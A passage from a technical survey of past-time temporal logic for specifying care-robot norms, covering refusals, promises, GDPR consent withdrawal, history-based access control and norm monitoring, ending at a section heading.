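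The second row matters in practice because the current step is always the last step of the trace so far. Suppose the robot may say "welcome back" only to someone who matches an earlier visitor on all the features. The pure-past condition for this norm grows exponentially with the number of features. The future formula is short but of little help to a running robot, which would have to re-evaluate it over the whole trace at every visit or remember every combination of features that has appeared. A list of past visitors works better for this norm than either formula.

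*Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of this work published two years later, connects formula length with the time planning takes. Planning here means deciding whether the robot has a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the people around it do. On finite traces, this takes exponential time in the worst case for pure-past formulas and doubly exponential time for future ones. A past formula is therefore the better input if the norm has a short one, but the advantage disappears if the shortest past formula is exponentially long.

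On endless traces, prohibitions have a standard past form, G(α), in which α is pure-past. Any future formula that uses only X, G and R, with negation only directly in front of propositions, is equivalent to a formula of this form. The G(α) form can be exponentially shorter than the future formula. Artale and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that it can also be much longer, and that the same is true of F(α), the corresponding form for requirements that something happen. Their candidate example for F(α) amounts to "there is a moment from which each of n guests stays seated until served". The future formula needs one "until" for each guest. The only past formula they found goes through every order in which the robot might serve the guests, and ten guests allow 3,628,800 orders.

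### Turning future formulas into past ones

A designer who already has future formulas may want to convert them to past ones. For LTL in general, the best known conversions take triply exponential time. *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster method for formulas whose only temporal operators are X and F, or X and G. It takes singly exponential time, which is the best possible because some of the resulting past formulas must be exponentially long.

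The algorithm's first stage rewrites a formula from the point of view of the latest step it refers to. For example, ask ∧ XX answer ("the robot asks now and gets an answer two steps later") becomes XX(YY ask ∧ answer), which places the answer two steps from now and the question two steps before the answer. Other rules move X outwards past F and split formulas at each "or". The second stage builds a past formula from a tree of the remaining events. The reasoning tool BLACK includes the algorithm.

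The method covers a norm under which a refusal lasts forever, because the future formula, G(refuse → XG ¬ask), uses only X and G. An equivalent past formula is G(ask → ¬YO refuse). The method does not cover the refusal norm with reopening or the invitation norm, because their future versions need R. Norms with a reset event need history most often, and for these a designer still has to write the past formula by hand or use one of the slower conversions.

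### What a planner with future formulas can do

Robotics researchers have mostly used the future operators. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares its rooms with a person who makes messes, some of them harmful. The robot has four norms, each weighted by importance.

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
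| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | for every person h, G(human(h) → (¬talk U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | for every x, G(human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 |

The planner turns each formula into an automaton that runs alongside its model of the rooms and stores whatever history the norm requires, so the robot can still act on past events when its norms are written with future operators. The planner computes a policy for the whole run from step 0, which is the setting of the equivalence theorem, so in principle it could handle any norm that LTL with past can express. Kasenberg and Scheutz list X, F, G and U but not R, though reopen R ¬ask can be rewritten as ¬(¬reopen U ask).

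However, the four norms do not test this ability. Three of them concern only the current situation. The fourth, about talking, is also a static rule despite appearing to involve time, and can be written as G(talking(h) → ¬talk). Its formula instead uses U, which requires the awaited event to happen, so it is true exactly when the robot is silent whenever a person is speaking and nobody speaks forever. This last condition constrains the people rather than the robot. If someone never stopped talking, the robot would violate the norm even if it stayed silent.

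### Are past formulas easier to read?

Advocates of past operators often call them more natural. Laroussinie and colleagues say it is well known that past operators make some specifications easier to write, and they present their results about formula length as a formal justification. Artale and colleagues find it "hard to deny" that some planning goals are more natural in past form, such as goal ∧ H safety_rule, which means reaching the goal after obeying the safety rule throughout. But a shorter formula is not necessarily easier to understand, and neither group tested whether readers find past formulas easier.

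People tested on temporal logic have made many mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) ran a first survey to collect likely mistakes, then gave questions to 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. When putting formulas into English, the three groups got 23%, 15% and 24% of the answers wrong, respectively. When writing formulas for English sentences, they got 47%, 28% and 47% wrong.

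Half of the 57 students, and nine of the eleven, at some point misread U as allowing the awaited event never to happen. In the robot's norm about talking, the formula requires that event to happen, but the English does not. Another common mistake was to attach a condition to the wrong step, for example by taking the second part of an if-then formula to concern the next step. In the refusal norm, this mistake would move the ban one step earlier or later.

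Even people with experience in temporal logic often write incorrect formulas. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers, including some from experts at a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The experts got 34% of their written formulas wrong. *STL* (2023), which concerns people who use temporal-logic specifications to check how a system will behave, concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret and that experts overestimate how easy they are.

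All the operators in Greenman's two studies are future-time operators, as are the four in *Eventually, Understanding*, the 2026 slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues. The studies therefore show that temporal formulas are hard, but they do not compare past formulas with future ones. People may well misread S much as they misread U. For example, a reader could think ¬leave S invite is true when nobody has ever told the robot to leave, even though the formula also requires an invitation.

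The browser game *Tempus fugit* offers weak evidence that past operators are easier to learn than future ones. Bisping and colleagues introduce "previously", "historically" and "once" in its early levels and the future operators later. The player can see the past part of the trace on the screen, which probably helps. But the paper describes the game's design and reports no measurements of what players learned. The game's spell cards also leave out "since", the operator that the refusal and invitation norms depend on.

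Past formulas can go wrong at step 0, even when specialists write them. In the slides for the talk *Temporal logic with forgettable past*, Markey treats the past formula ¬F(accepted ∧ YH ¬submit) and the future formula ¬(¬submit U accepted) as initially equivalent ways to say "accepted only if submitted earlier". But if Y is false at step 0, as it is in the paper of the same name, the future formula forbids an acceptance at step 0 and the past formula allows it. Replacing YH ¬submit with ¬YO submit fixes the past formula. The formula that Artale and colleagues print for "some later visitor matches the first" has a similar flaw. It is also true whenever the first visitor has none of the features, even if nobody matches later. Adding a condition that excludes step 0 fixes it, and the theorem about length still holds.

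A designer who might misread a formula can still test it on short traces. In the finite-trace surveys, participants wrongly answered only 2% to 8% of the questions about whether a trace satisfied a formula, compared with 21% to 34% of those that required them to write a formula. A good set of test traces for the refusal norm would include a question at step 0, a question in the same step as a refusal, a reopening in the same step as a question, and a trace that ends with a refusal.

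### A rule for choosing

The English wording of a norm is usually enough to decide which kind of formula to use. If the norm permits or forbids an action because of what has happened, the designer should write G(action → condition) with a pure-past condition. The robot can then check the condition before it acts, and a breach can be detected at the step where the wrongful action occurs. "Do not ask again unless he reopens the subject" and "enter only if invited" both have this form.

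If a norm requires something to happen later, the designer should use future operators, because a pure-past formula can express that the robot has not yet brought the pills but cannot by itself require the robot to bring them. Some norms both depend on the past and require something later, and Gabbay's separation theorem guarantees that any formula for such a norm can be split into pure-past and pure-future parts.

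There are two exceptions. If the planning software accepts only future operators, the designer should still write the past version first, then translate the whole formula at once and compare the two versions on test traces, especially for what the robot may do before any event has occurred. If applying the norm requires comparing the current situation with many details of earlier ones, as "welcome back" does, the robot should store those details as data, and the formula should represent the result of the comparison with a single proposition.

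## Writing a norm against repeating a refused request

The basic norm, G(ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse)), forbids the robot from proposing the evening walk while a refusal stands. The designer still has several decisions to make, and each one changes the formula. In the table, semicolons separate the steps of a trace, and the last two columns give the verdict on the robot's last question.

| Decision | Rule, with G in front | Trace | Basic norm | Variant |
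|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor's advice to walk also reopens the subject | ask → ¬Y(¬(reopen ∨ advise) S refuse) | refuse; advise; ask | breach | no breach |
| A refusal lapses at midnight | ask → ¬Y(¬(reopen ∨ midnight) S refuse) | refuse; midnight; ask | breach | no breach |
| The man's refusal also covers asking his daughter to take him out | (ask ∨ askDaughter) → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse) | refuse; askDaughter | no breach | breach |
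| The robot may give one reminder | ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S (ask ∧ Y(¬reopen S refuse))) | refuse; ask | breach | no breach |
| "Not now" holds until his television programme ends | ask → (¬Y(¬reopen S refuse) ∧ ¬Y(¬(reopen ∨ ends) S notNow)) | notNow; ask | no breach | breach |

### Choosing between the variants

Only events outside the robot's control should count as reopening. If *reopen* were true whenever anybody mentioned the walk, the robot could remark that the man's shoes are by the door and propose the walk one step later without breaking the rule. Using the formula also requires deciding beforehand whether "Shall we get some air?" is the same request as "Would you like a walk?"

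Midnight is a convenient expiry time because a clock can supply it as an ordinary event, but a refusal made at 11:55 p.m. lasts only five minutes. A designer who wants every refusal to last 24 hours needs a metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. In such a logic, ¬reopen S[0,24h] refuse is true if the man refused at most 24 hours ago and has not reopened the subject since. To evaluate this formula, the monitor has to store the time of the refusal.

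Combining the interval with Y can give the wrong result if a new step starts only when something happens. Suppose the man refuses at six in the evening and the next event is the robot's question at eight the following evening. Y moves the evaluation back to the previous step, when the man had just refused, so the formula forbids a question asked 26 hours after the refusal. If steps occur at regular ticks, the error is at most one tick.

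Requests to a whole household raise a further problem. Suppose the robot wants to play music in the living room, and the man (1) and his daughter (2) can each refuse. A designer might pool their answers:

ask → ¬Y(¬(reopen₁ ∨ reopen₂) S (refuse₁ ∨ refuse₂))

On the trace refuse₁; reopen₂; ask, this rule permits the question, because the daughter has lifted her father's refusal. If only the person who refused may lift the refusal, each person needs a separate condition:

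ask → (¬Y(¬reopen₁ S refuse₁) ∧ ¬Y(¬reopen₂ S refuse₂))

In the rule about reminders, ask ∧ Y(¬reopen S refuse) is true when the robot asks while a refusal stands, which is what makes a question a reminder. The rule forbids any question after a reminder until the man reopens the subject. On the trace refuse; ask; refuse; ask, the first question is the permitted reminder and the second is a breach. A designer might think it fairer to allow one reminder per refusal, and so let a new refusal cancel the record of the last reminder:

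ask → ¬Y(¬(reopen ∨ refuse) S (ask ∧ Y(¬reopen S refuse)))

This permits both questions on the same trace. The robot can keep asking as long as the man keeps refusing, which the norm should prevent.

"Not now" needs its own proposition because the basic norm can't handle it correctly. If the robot ignores the reply, the norm lets it ask again at once. If the robot records it as *refuse*, the trace notNow; ends; ask becomes a breach, although the man only asked it to wait. Under the variant, a firm "no" during the programme still holds after the programme ends, since *ends* lifts only the postponement. If a later "not now" should replace an earlier "no", the designer can add *notNow* to the events that lift a refusal.

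### Three common errors

The simplest mistake is to use "once" where the norm needs "since":

G(ask → ¬YO refuse)

This formula, from the previous section, makes a refusal last forever. On the trace refuse; reopen; ask, it wrongly treats the last step as a breach. Adding a second "once" gives ask → (¬YO refuse ∨ YO reopen), which is correct on that trace but wrongly permits the last question in refuse; reopen; refuse; ask. The two "once" conditions do not compare which event came last, so one reopening cancels every later refusal.

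Another mistake is to leave out Y:

G(ask → ¬(¬reopen S refuse))

A one-step trace containing both *ask* and *refuse* exposes this error, because the formula reports a breach. A misplaced Y is harder to notice. The rule ask → ¬(¬reopen S Y refuse) handles the one-step trace correctly, and it also gives the right verdict if the man reopens the matter more than one step after refusing. But on refuse; reopen; ask it wrongly reports a breach. Y refuse becomes true one step after the refusal, and S does not check ¬reopen at that step, so a reopening there has no effect.

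The third error is to omit a reset event. If the designer omits all of them, ¬reopen S refuse becomes true S refuse, which is equivalent to O refuse, the formula in the first error. Perhaps more often, the designer includes one reset event but omits another that the formula needs. Suppose the man refuses the walk, then goes out an hour later without saying anything. If *reopen* covers only what he says, the formula still treats his refusal as in force a month later. Testing the formula on the trace refuse; walk; ask reveals the error, and ¬(reopen ∨ walk) S refuse corrects it.

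### A fresh start: the operator N

A reset event lifts one kind of ban. Sometimes a designer wants to wipe out the whole history, for example when the robot moves to a new household. Laroussinie and colleagues studied an operator for this in 2002: N, "from now on", which the previous section used for an alarm with a reset button. Its definition is:

σ, t ⊨ Nφ exactly when σ≥t, 0 ⊨ φ

Here σ≥t is the trace from step t onwards, renumbered so that step t becomes step 0. Inside N, the current step has no predecessor. N Yφ is therefore always false, and N(φ S ψ) is equivalent to Nψ, because there is no earlier step at which ψ could have been true. N makes no difference to a formula that has only future operators.

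Let *fresh* be true at a step where the robot makes a fresh start, and let *norm* stand for ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse). Copying the alarm formula gives G(fresh → NG norm), which is wrong for refusals. On the trace fresh; refuse; fresh; ask, the last question should be acceptable because the second fresh start came after the refusal. The formula forbids it because the first *fresh* requires the norm to hold at every later step, given everything since step 0, including the refusal. The alarm formula avoids this problem because an alarm with a cause since the latest reset also has a cause since every earlier reset. A prohibition is stricter over a longer history, so meeting it since the latest fresh start doesn't guarantee meeting it since an earlier one.

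A correct formula has to end each period when the next one begins:

G((start ∨ fresh) → N((X fresh) R norm))

As before, *start* is true only at step 0. From there and from each fresh start, the norm applies up to and including the last step before the next fresh start. The same rule needs no N if *fresh* becomes another reset event:

G(ask → (fresh ∨ ¬Y(¬(reopen ∨ fresh) S refuse)))

For a single norm, this is easier to read. N is more useful when a long formula refers to the past in many places and all of those references should exclude everything before the same moment. That also makes N risky, because it would discard the robot's outstanding promises along with the old refusals if both were inside it.

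The extra memory that N requires for verification is unavoidable in the worst case. Laroussinie and colleagues proved that model checking, which determines whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula, is EXPSPACE-complete with N, meaning it is as hard as any problem that exponential memory can solve. Without N, it is only PSPACE-complete. A single N inside a single G is enough to make it EXPSPACE-complete. The proof encodes the problem of tiling a grid with 2ᵐ columns. N excludes everything before the current tile, which lets a short formula refer to the next tile in the same column even though exponentially many tiles lie between them.

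Testing a formula on one known run takes much less time than verifying the whole robot. The time grows at most in proportion to the run's length times the square of the formula's length, even if the run ends in a loop that repeats forever. So a designer can try out a formula with N on recorded traces even when full verification is impractical.

### Privacy norms and contextual integrity

Researchers have used the same operators to formalise written rules, especially rules about personal data. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) formalised parts of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. Their model has positive norms, which allow a transmission, and negative norms, which forbid one, and both can depend on whom the information is about and on past and future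 actions. The researchers report that the model captures many privacy notions in three American laws: HIPAA on health records, COPPA on children's data online and GLBA on financial data.

One GLBA clause, which *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* uses as an example, requires a financial institution to notify consumers if it shares their private information with unaffiliated companies. The notice may come before or after the sharing. Without the names of the parties, the clause becomes:

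G(share → (O notify ∨ F notify))

The clause as summarised is weak because the F notify in its formula has no deadline. An institution can share the data and stay silent for any finite number of steps without breaking the rule.

The same work formalised only the descriptive part of the theory, which sets out a setting's norms. Whether those norms are good is a question for moral argument. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, a later paper by DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, covers the laws themselves more fully. It formalises all the parts of both laws that concern the transmission of information, which required developing a richer logic.

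### Consent and its withdrawal in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people withdraw consent at any time. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, translated parts of eight of its 99 articles into a metric logic whose propositions can name people and items of data. Leaving out the names, their formula for Article 7(3), on withdrawal, is:

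use → (O ground ∨ (¬revoke S consent))

An organisation may use the data if it has ever claimed another legal ground, or if the person has consented and not revoked the consent since. The formula for Article 6(1), on lawful processing in general, uses only "once": use → O(consent ∨ ground). The trace consent; revoke; use violates the formula with "since" but satisfies the one with "once".

A refusal forbids an action, unlike consent, which permits one while it stands. The refusal norm is therefore closest to the right to restrict processing, which Arfelt and colleagues formalise as a ban on using the data while ¬repeal S restrict is true.

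None of these formulas uses the operator Y. Under Article 7(3), as reproduced by GDPR-Text, withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing. If a use and a later revocation share a step, however, the formula reports the lawful use as a breach. The log must therefore put the two events in separate steps, which the logic allows even if both have the same timestamp.

To test the formulas, Arfelt and colleagues took a foundation's log of 12,151 events in the handling of 587 grant applications. They translated its entries into legal actions such as *consent* and *use*, and the monitoring tool MonPoly found 17 violations. Eight were uses of data without legal grounds, mostly because applicants had supplied an account number before approval. In eight more cases, applicants had withdrawn their applications but the foundation never deleted them. In the remaining case, the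 foundation recorded a payment after it should have deleted the data. The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation had not broken the law. The test provides little evidence about "since", because the translation has no entry for revoking consent, and without revocations ¬revoke S consent and O consent always have the same truth value.

Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, built a system that blocks unlawful uses, and corrected two errors in the earlier formulas. One was that nothing tied the data to the person who had consented, so anybody's consent could justify a use. This resembles the daughter lifting her father's refusal. The other concerned the right to object, which Arfelt and colleagues had written as:

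use → (¬object S ground)

On the trace `ground; object; ground; use`, this permits the use, so the organisation can override the objection by claiming the same ground again, much as a robot could reopen a subject by mentioning it. Hublet and colleagues instead forbid a use whenever `O(object ∧ O ground)` is true. Claiming the ground again then has no effect, but because the formula relies on "once", the objection lasts forever for that item of data, even if the person later consents to its use. Banning use while `¬consent S (object ∧ O ground)` is true would let the person, but not the organisation, lift the objection.

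Hublet and colleagues also use an "inclusive since", φ S (φ ∧ ψ), which also requires φ at the step where ψ is true. If somebody consents and revokes that consent in the same step, ordinary "since" leaves the consent in force, while the inclusive version cancels it, so the inclusive version is the cautious choice for consent. Ordinary "since" is the cautious choice for refusals, because it keeps the robot silent when a refusal and a reopening happen in the same step.

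Large parts of the GDPR cannot be written as such formulas. Some articles concern the organisation, such as the duty to appoint a data protection officer. Others concern what a message says, and a log can show only that somebody sent it. A monitor can check that an organisation claimed a legal ground, but not that the claim would hold up in court. The rule against storing data for longer than necessary has a formula, collect → F delete, but no finite log can violate it. Erasure on request is easier to monitor because its formula sets a deadline of 30 days.

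A norm language can also handle withdrawal without "since". In the one that Chopra and Singh's *Custard* applies to patients' health records, a permission counts if it is "Allowed except Revoked". An event that has occurred cannot be undone, so a revoked permission can never become valid again. A patient who changes their mind again creates a new permission with its own identifier. Giving each consent a separate record avoids the first error above, but the store of records keeps growing.

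Withdrawal is easy to neglect outside logic too. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2024) notes that many studies had checked whether websites' consent banners offered a reject button, but that researchers and regulators had overlooked whether users could later withdraw consent.

### Access that depends on past behaviour

In history-based access control, what a program or user has done so far determines what it may do next. Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone (2006), in *A Logical Framework for Reputation Systems*, wrote such policies as pure-past formulas. One is the Chinese Wall policy, which prevents conflicts of interest: a consultant who has seen one bank's files may not open a rival bank's. Let *d* be true when the consultant opens a file belonging to a particular client, and *c* when they open a file belonging to any client in the same line of business. The consultant may open that client's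 files if this condition is true:

O d ∨ H ¬c

They must either have worked with this client before or never have opened a file from that line of business. This restriction never expires, just as a refusal stays in force if there is no reset event.

That permanence can be too strict. Krukow and colleagues describe a buyer on an auction site who deals only with sellers that have never left negative feedback after receiving payment. A single mistaken entry rules a seller out forever. They add counting, so that the policy can require good behaviour in at least 98% of past dealings. Pure-past formulas alone cannot express such a proportion.

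The basic language could also state rules about only one named file at a time. With variables, the rule that a program may open only files it has created becomes H ∀x(open(x) → O create(x)). Krukow and colleagues used a prototype for Java programs to test a similar policy, which allowed a network connection only if the program had previously written every file it had read. The prototype stopped a test program when it tried to connect to a website after reading a file called "secret.txt".

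Judging by the printed log, the policy seems to have been stricter than intended. While preparing the connection, Java itself read a system library that the program had never written. That read alone was enough for the formula to forbid the connection, so a harmless program that triggered the same read would have failed too.

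## Writing a norm to keep promises

A refusal only forbids things, but a promise also requires the robot to act, so a promise norm needs both directions of time. Whether the promise to bring the man his pills at half past seven still binds the robot depends on the past, through the formula from the first section:

pending = ¬(kept ∨ released) S promised

The duty to bring the pills concerns later steps and needs a future operator.

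### Three norms about the same promise

Let *contrary* be true at a step where the robot starts something that would leave it unable to bring the pills on time, and let *end* be true where the man goes to bed and the evening's interaction is over. A designer might want any of these norms:

- **No contrary action:** G(contrary → ¬pending)
- **Nothing left pending:** G(end → ¬pending)
- **Every promise kept eventually:** G(promised → F(kept ∨ released))

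Whether the proposition *contrary* is true of an action depends on when the action starts and how long it takes. A two-hour charge is harmless at lunchtime but contrary to the promise at half past six, so another program has to predict how long each action will take. Unlike the refusal norm, the ban on contrary actions does not use the operator Y, because the robot controls both the promise and the charging. If it promises the pills and starts a long charge in the same step, that should count as a breach.

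In the next trace, the robot promises to bring the pills and goes upstairs to charge. Nothing happens for a step, the man goes to bed, and then the robot brings the pills.

| Step | True propositions | pending | contrary → ¬pending | end → ¬pending | Promise kept or released so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | promised | true | true | true | not yet |
| 1 | contrary | true | **false** | true | not yet |
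| 2 | none | true | true | true | not yet |
| 3 | end | true | true | **false** | not yet |
| 4 | kept | false | true | true | yes |

Both norms are safety properties because a monitor can report the contrary action at step 1 and the pending promise at step 3, and no later event can undo either breach. "Every promise kept eventually" is a liveness property, which no finite trace can break. If the pills had not come at step 4 or in the next thousand steps, they could still have come later. A finite trace cannot confirm the norm either, because the robot might make another promise tomorrow and never keep it, so a monitor for this norm alone would never have anything to report.

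The monitor therefore needs an end point or a deadline. On a trace that stops at *end*, "nothing left pending" and "every promise kept eventually" give the same verdict, except when the man releases the robot in the same step as the promise. That release satisfies F, but under S the promise remains pending. The "inclusive since" that Hublet and colleagues used for consent removes the difference: ¬(kept ∨ released) S (promised ∧ ¬(kept ∨ released)).

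For a deadline, a clock can supply an event *due* at half past seven, and the norm becomes G(due → ¬pending). Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos (2011), in *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations*, write deadlines with "until" instead. For the pills, their pattern gives:

G(promised → (¬due U ((kept ∨ released) ∧ ¬due)))

If the pills have not come by half past seven, both versions report a breach at that step. If they arrive in the same step as *due*, they are on time under the past version but late under the "until" version. If the clock fails and *due* never occurs, the "until" version still requires the pills at some point, while the past version requires nothing. Neither version works for a promise like "I'll tidy the shed one of these days" unless the designer invents a deadline for it.

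### Gabbay's separation theorem

Some formulas mix the two directions of time. F(kept ∧ H ¬contrary) means that the robot will at some point bring the pills, having done nothing contrary up to then. Dov Gabbay's separation theorem guarantees that any formula of LTL with past can be rewritten, using only "and", "or" and "not", as a combination of formulas that each concern only the past, only the present or only the future. Hodkinson and Reynolds, in *Separation*, work through an example of the same shape. For the pills, the result is:

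H ¬contrary ∧ (¬contrary U (kept ∧ ¬contrary))

The part with H covers the robot's record so far, and a monitor can evaluate it now. The part with U covers what the robot still has to do. Both parts also include the current step, because the operators here are reflexive. The rewritten formula needs U even though the original has only F and H. Hodkinson and Reynolds point out that "eventually" and its past counterpart cannot separate this formula by themselves, because they cannot express what must hold in between.

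The two formulas agree at every step of a trace, so the theorem implies the weaker result about equal expressive power at step 0. But Hodkinson and Reynolds warn that the rewriting is probably non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time it takes or the length of the result. A designer should therefore write norms in separated form from the start. This is easy for promises, because the condition that binds the robot lies in the past and the duty lies in the future.

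In 1987 Gabbay proposed writing whole programs in this form. We can read a future formula as a description of what will happen or as an order to make it happen. Since the future is still open, a computer can treat the formula as an order. A program is then a list of rules, all of which apply at every step:

G((past₁ → future₁) ∧ … ∧ (pastₙ → futureₙ))

For the pills, the rule could be pending → F(kept ∨ released), which renews the duty at every step while the promise still binds the robot.

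### One promise in MetateM

MetateM is a programming language that executes such rules directly. *METATEM* (Fisher, 2006) describes a version in which a translation first replaces the past operators with extra propositions that record the history, much like the flags discussed earlier. Three kinds of rule remain. An initial rule constrains step 0, a step rule constrains the next step, and a "sometime" rule creates a duty to make one proposition true eventually.

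Let *settled* be true when the robot has just brought the pills or the man has just released it. The program has the sometime rule promised → F settled. It also has a step rule, nurse → X ¬kept, which stops the robot from interrupting while the nurse is with him. The execution cycle then handles the promise as follows:

1. At step 0 the nurse is in the room and the robot makes the promise. The interpreter compares the rules with the history, finds *promised* true and fires the sometime rule. This puts F settled on a list of outstanding duties.
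2. The interpreter uses the step rules to work out what may be true next. Because of the nurse, *kept* has to be false at step 1.
3. It builds step 1 and attempts the oldest duties first. It cannot satisfy F settled yet, so it carries the duty forward.
4. The nurse has gone by step 1, so no rule blocks a delivery at step 2. The interpreter makes *kept* true, the robot brings the pills, and F settled comes off the list.

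If the man had said "never mind" at step 1, his message would have made *released* true and cleared the duty in the same way.

If the interpreter tries the oldest duties first, it finds a run that satisfies all the rules whenever one exists. It sometimes has to backtrack, returning to an earlier choice and trying another when a duty has stayed on the list longer than a limit that depends on the rules. Fisher notes that a program cannot backtrack past a message it has already sent, and likewise the robot can't take back a promise that the man has heard. The man and the nurse also control some of the propositions. The guarantee therefore applies to a plan that the interpreter works out before anyone acts, not to what happens that evening.

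Later versions let an agent reorder its duties. In Fisher's example, an agent has the duties to be famous, sleep, eat lunch and make lunch, in that order. It moves making lunch to the front because eating lunch depends on it. It moves being famous to the end because it has no plan for achieving that. A robot could similarly put the pills ahead of an older promise to water the plants. But the order has to remain fair, or the robot could keep putting more urgent promises first and never water the plants.

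### Expectations that the robot can fulfil or violate

MetateM relies on the interpreter to carry out its duties, but a monitor has to allow for failure. Cranefield and Winikoff designed a logic for this in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*. Its rules have the form λ → Exp ρ, where λ is a condition on the past and present and ρ is a constraint on the future. Exp marks ρ as expected, so ρ can turn out false without causing a contradiction.

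In their example, a customer who has placed an order should not place another before paying:

order → Exp X(¬order U pay)

Suppose the customer orders at step 1 and pays at step 3. The rule creates an expectation at step 1. At each later step the software rewrites it into whatever remains to be satisfied, a technique called formula progression. By step 2 the X is gone, leaving ¬order U pay, which the payment fulfils at step 3. If the customer also orders at step 2, that order violates the first expectation and creates a second, which the payment fulfils. The software labels each expectation with the step that created it, so it can report both the violation and the fulfilment of the same rule.

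Cranefield and Winikoff insist that the verdict at a given step must not depend on later steps. In the complete log of an evening when the pills arrived, F kept is already true at the step where the promise is made, though nobody could have known it then. Their operator TruncS cuts the trace off at the current step and counts a formula as true only if the steps so far establish it. The promise then counts as fulfilled only when the pills arrive.

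With the deadline formula from above, the rule for the pills is:

promised → Exp(¬due U ((kept ∨ released) ∧ ¬due))

The expectation stays unchanged until *kept*, *released* or *due* occurs. Either *kept* or *released* fulfils the expectation if it comes before *due*, and otherwise *due* violates it. An expectation in this logic can end only by being fulfilled or violated, so the designer has to write any right to cancel into ρ, and a release then counts as fulfilment. Anyone who wants to know how often the robot keeps its promises has to count *kept* separately.

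The 2011 paper lets one expectation depend on the outcome of another. For example, if a borrower violates a library's rule to return a book, a second rule can create the expectation of a fine. Similarly, if the robot misses the deadline for the pills, a second rule could require it to tell the man's daughter. Cranefield and colleagues had previously excluded such nested rules, but realised that they cause no difficulty, because the trace so far is always enough to determine whether a violation has occurred.

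### Agents that adopt new norms while running

A robot may also have to take on norms that its designers did not foresee. van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, describe agents that receive new norms as LTL formulas and adapt their behaviour at once. One of their examples is a rescue robot that must send the other agents a message before it leaves a room it has entered. A promise to bring the pills before charging has the same form. It translates into four rules, with an extra proposition *w* for "waiting":

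- promised → ¬charge
- promised → (w ∨ bring)
- w → X ¬charge
- w → X(w ∨ bring)

Here *w* has the same role as *pending*. It stays true until the robot brings the pills, and the robot may not charge in the meantime.

The agent's ordinary program proposes actions, and the agent takes one that satisfies all the norms. If none of them does, the agent may take any other action that satisfies the norms, including *wait*, which changes nothing around it. If no such action exists, the agent stops. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call an agent weakly compliant if every action it takes before stopping obeys the norms, and strongly compliant if it never has to stop. They argue that weak compliance is not enough. In a care facility, for example, the family may require a robot to leave the room as soon as they arrive, and a doctor may require it to hold a device immediately on request. If the family arrives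 just as the doctor asks, a robot that stops is weakly compliant even though it does neither.

They prove that any agent can comply strongly with any set of "before" norms, because it can always wait. For promises this is a weakness, since a robot that sits in a corner with a flat battery, neither charging nor bringing the pills, obeys all four rules. The framework leaves out rules with "eventually" so that an agent can check each rule on the transition from one step to the next. It can therefore enforce a rule against contrary actions, but not a rule that every promise is eventually kept.

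Strong compliance fails when two promises require different actions at the same step, since the agent performs only one action at a time. The agent does not look ahead, so it may promise to serve tea at half past seven when it has already promised the pills for that time. A designer can prevent this by making the agent check, before it makes a promise, that it will be able to keep it and that no other promise falls due at the same step.

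### Release, repetition and restarts

As with refusals, only the person concerned should be able to release the robot from a promise, and nothing the robot says should count as a release. The robot could still satisfy G(promised → F(kept ∨ released)) by pestering the man until he released it. A designer can forbid the robot to ask for a release more than once, using a formula like the one for reminders in the previous section.

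A release after the deadline has a more limited effect. If the man says "never mind" at eight, *pending* becomes false and the robot no longer has to bring the pills, but the breach at half past seven remains on record.

Two promises of the same thing need separate propositions, as the first section explained, even with future operators. Suppose the robot promises a glass of water to the man at two o'clock and another to his guest at five past. If both promises use the same proposition *kept*, delivering the first glass satisfies F *kept* for both. MetateM has the same problem, because one delivery removes every copy of the duty from the list. The logic of expectations gives the two promises different labels, but one *kept* still fulfils both.

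Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, address a related problem with rent, which is that a tenant's obligation could not recur every month in an earlier logic of deadlines. Mellema and Dignum's logic uses past operators and a clock, and it labels each violation with when the obligation began and when the violation occurred, so missed payments in March and April count separately. This works for rent because each period ends before the next begins. The two glasses of water have overlapping periods, and one delivery falls within both. Even with separate propositions for the man and the guest, someone or something has to decide which glass is which. If the robot merely assures the man twice that his pills are coming, one pair of propositions is enough.

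Restarts are easy to overlook. If the robot restarts at seven o'clock and begins a new trace, the promise from lunchtime is not in it, so *pending* is false and the robot considers itself free to charge. MetateM's list of duties also starts out empty. A newly adopted norm has the same blind spot, since it says nothing about promises that the robot made before adopting it. To prevent this, the robot can save the value of *pending* at every step and read it back when it restarts. If the saved value is true, a proposition *carried* is true at step 0 of the new trace, and the formula becomes:

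pending = ¬(kept ∨ released) S (promised ∨ carried)

A deadline can also pass while the robot is off. If the robot restarts at eight, the event *due* has already occurred, and checking G(due → ¬pending) would never reveal the breach. The robot should therefore check the clock when it starts and record any missed deadline at step 0. It can't check in a similar way whether the man said "never mind" while it was off, so it should ask him.

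### Can LTL state real norms?

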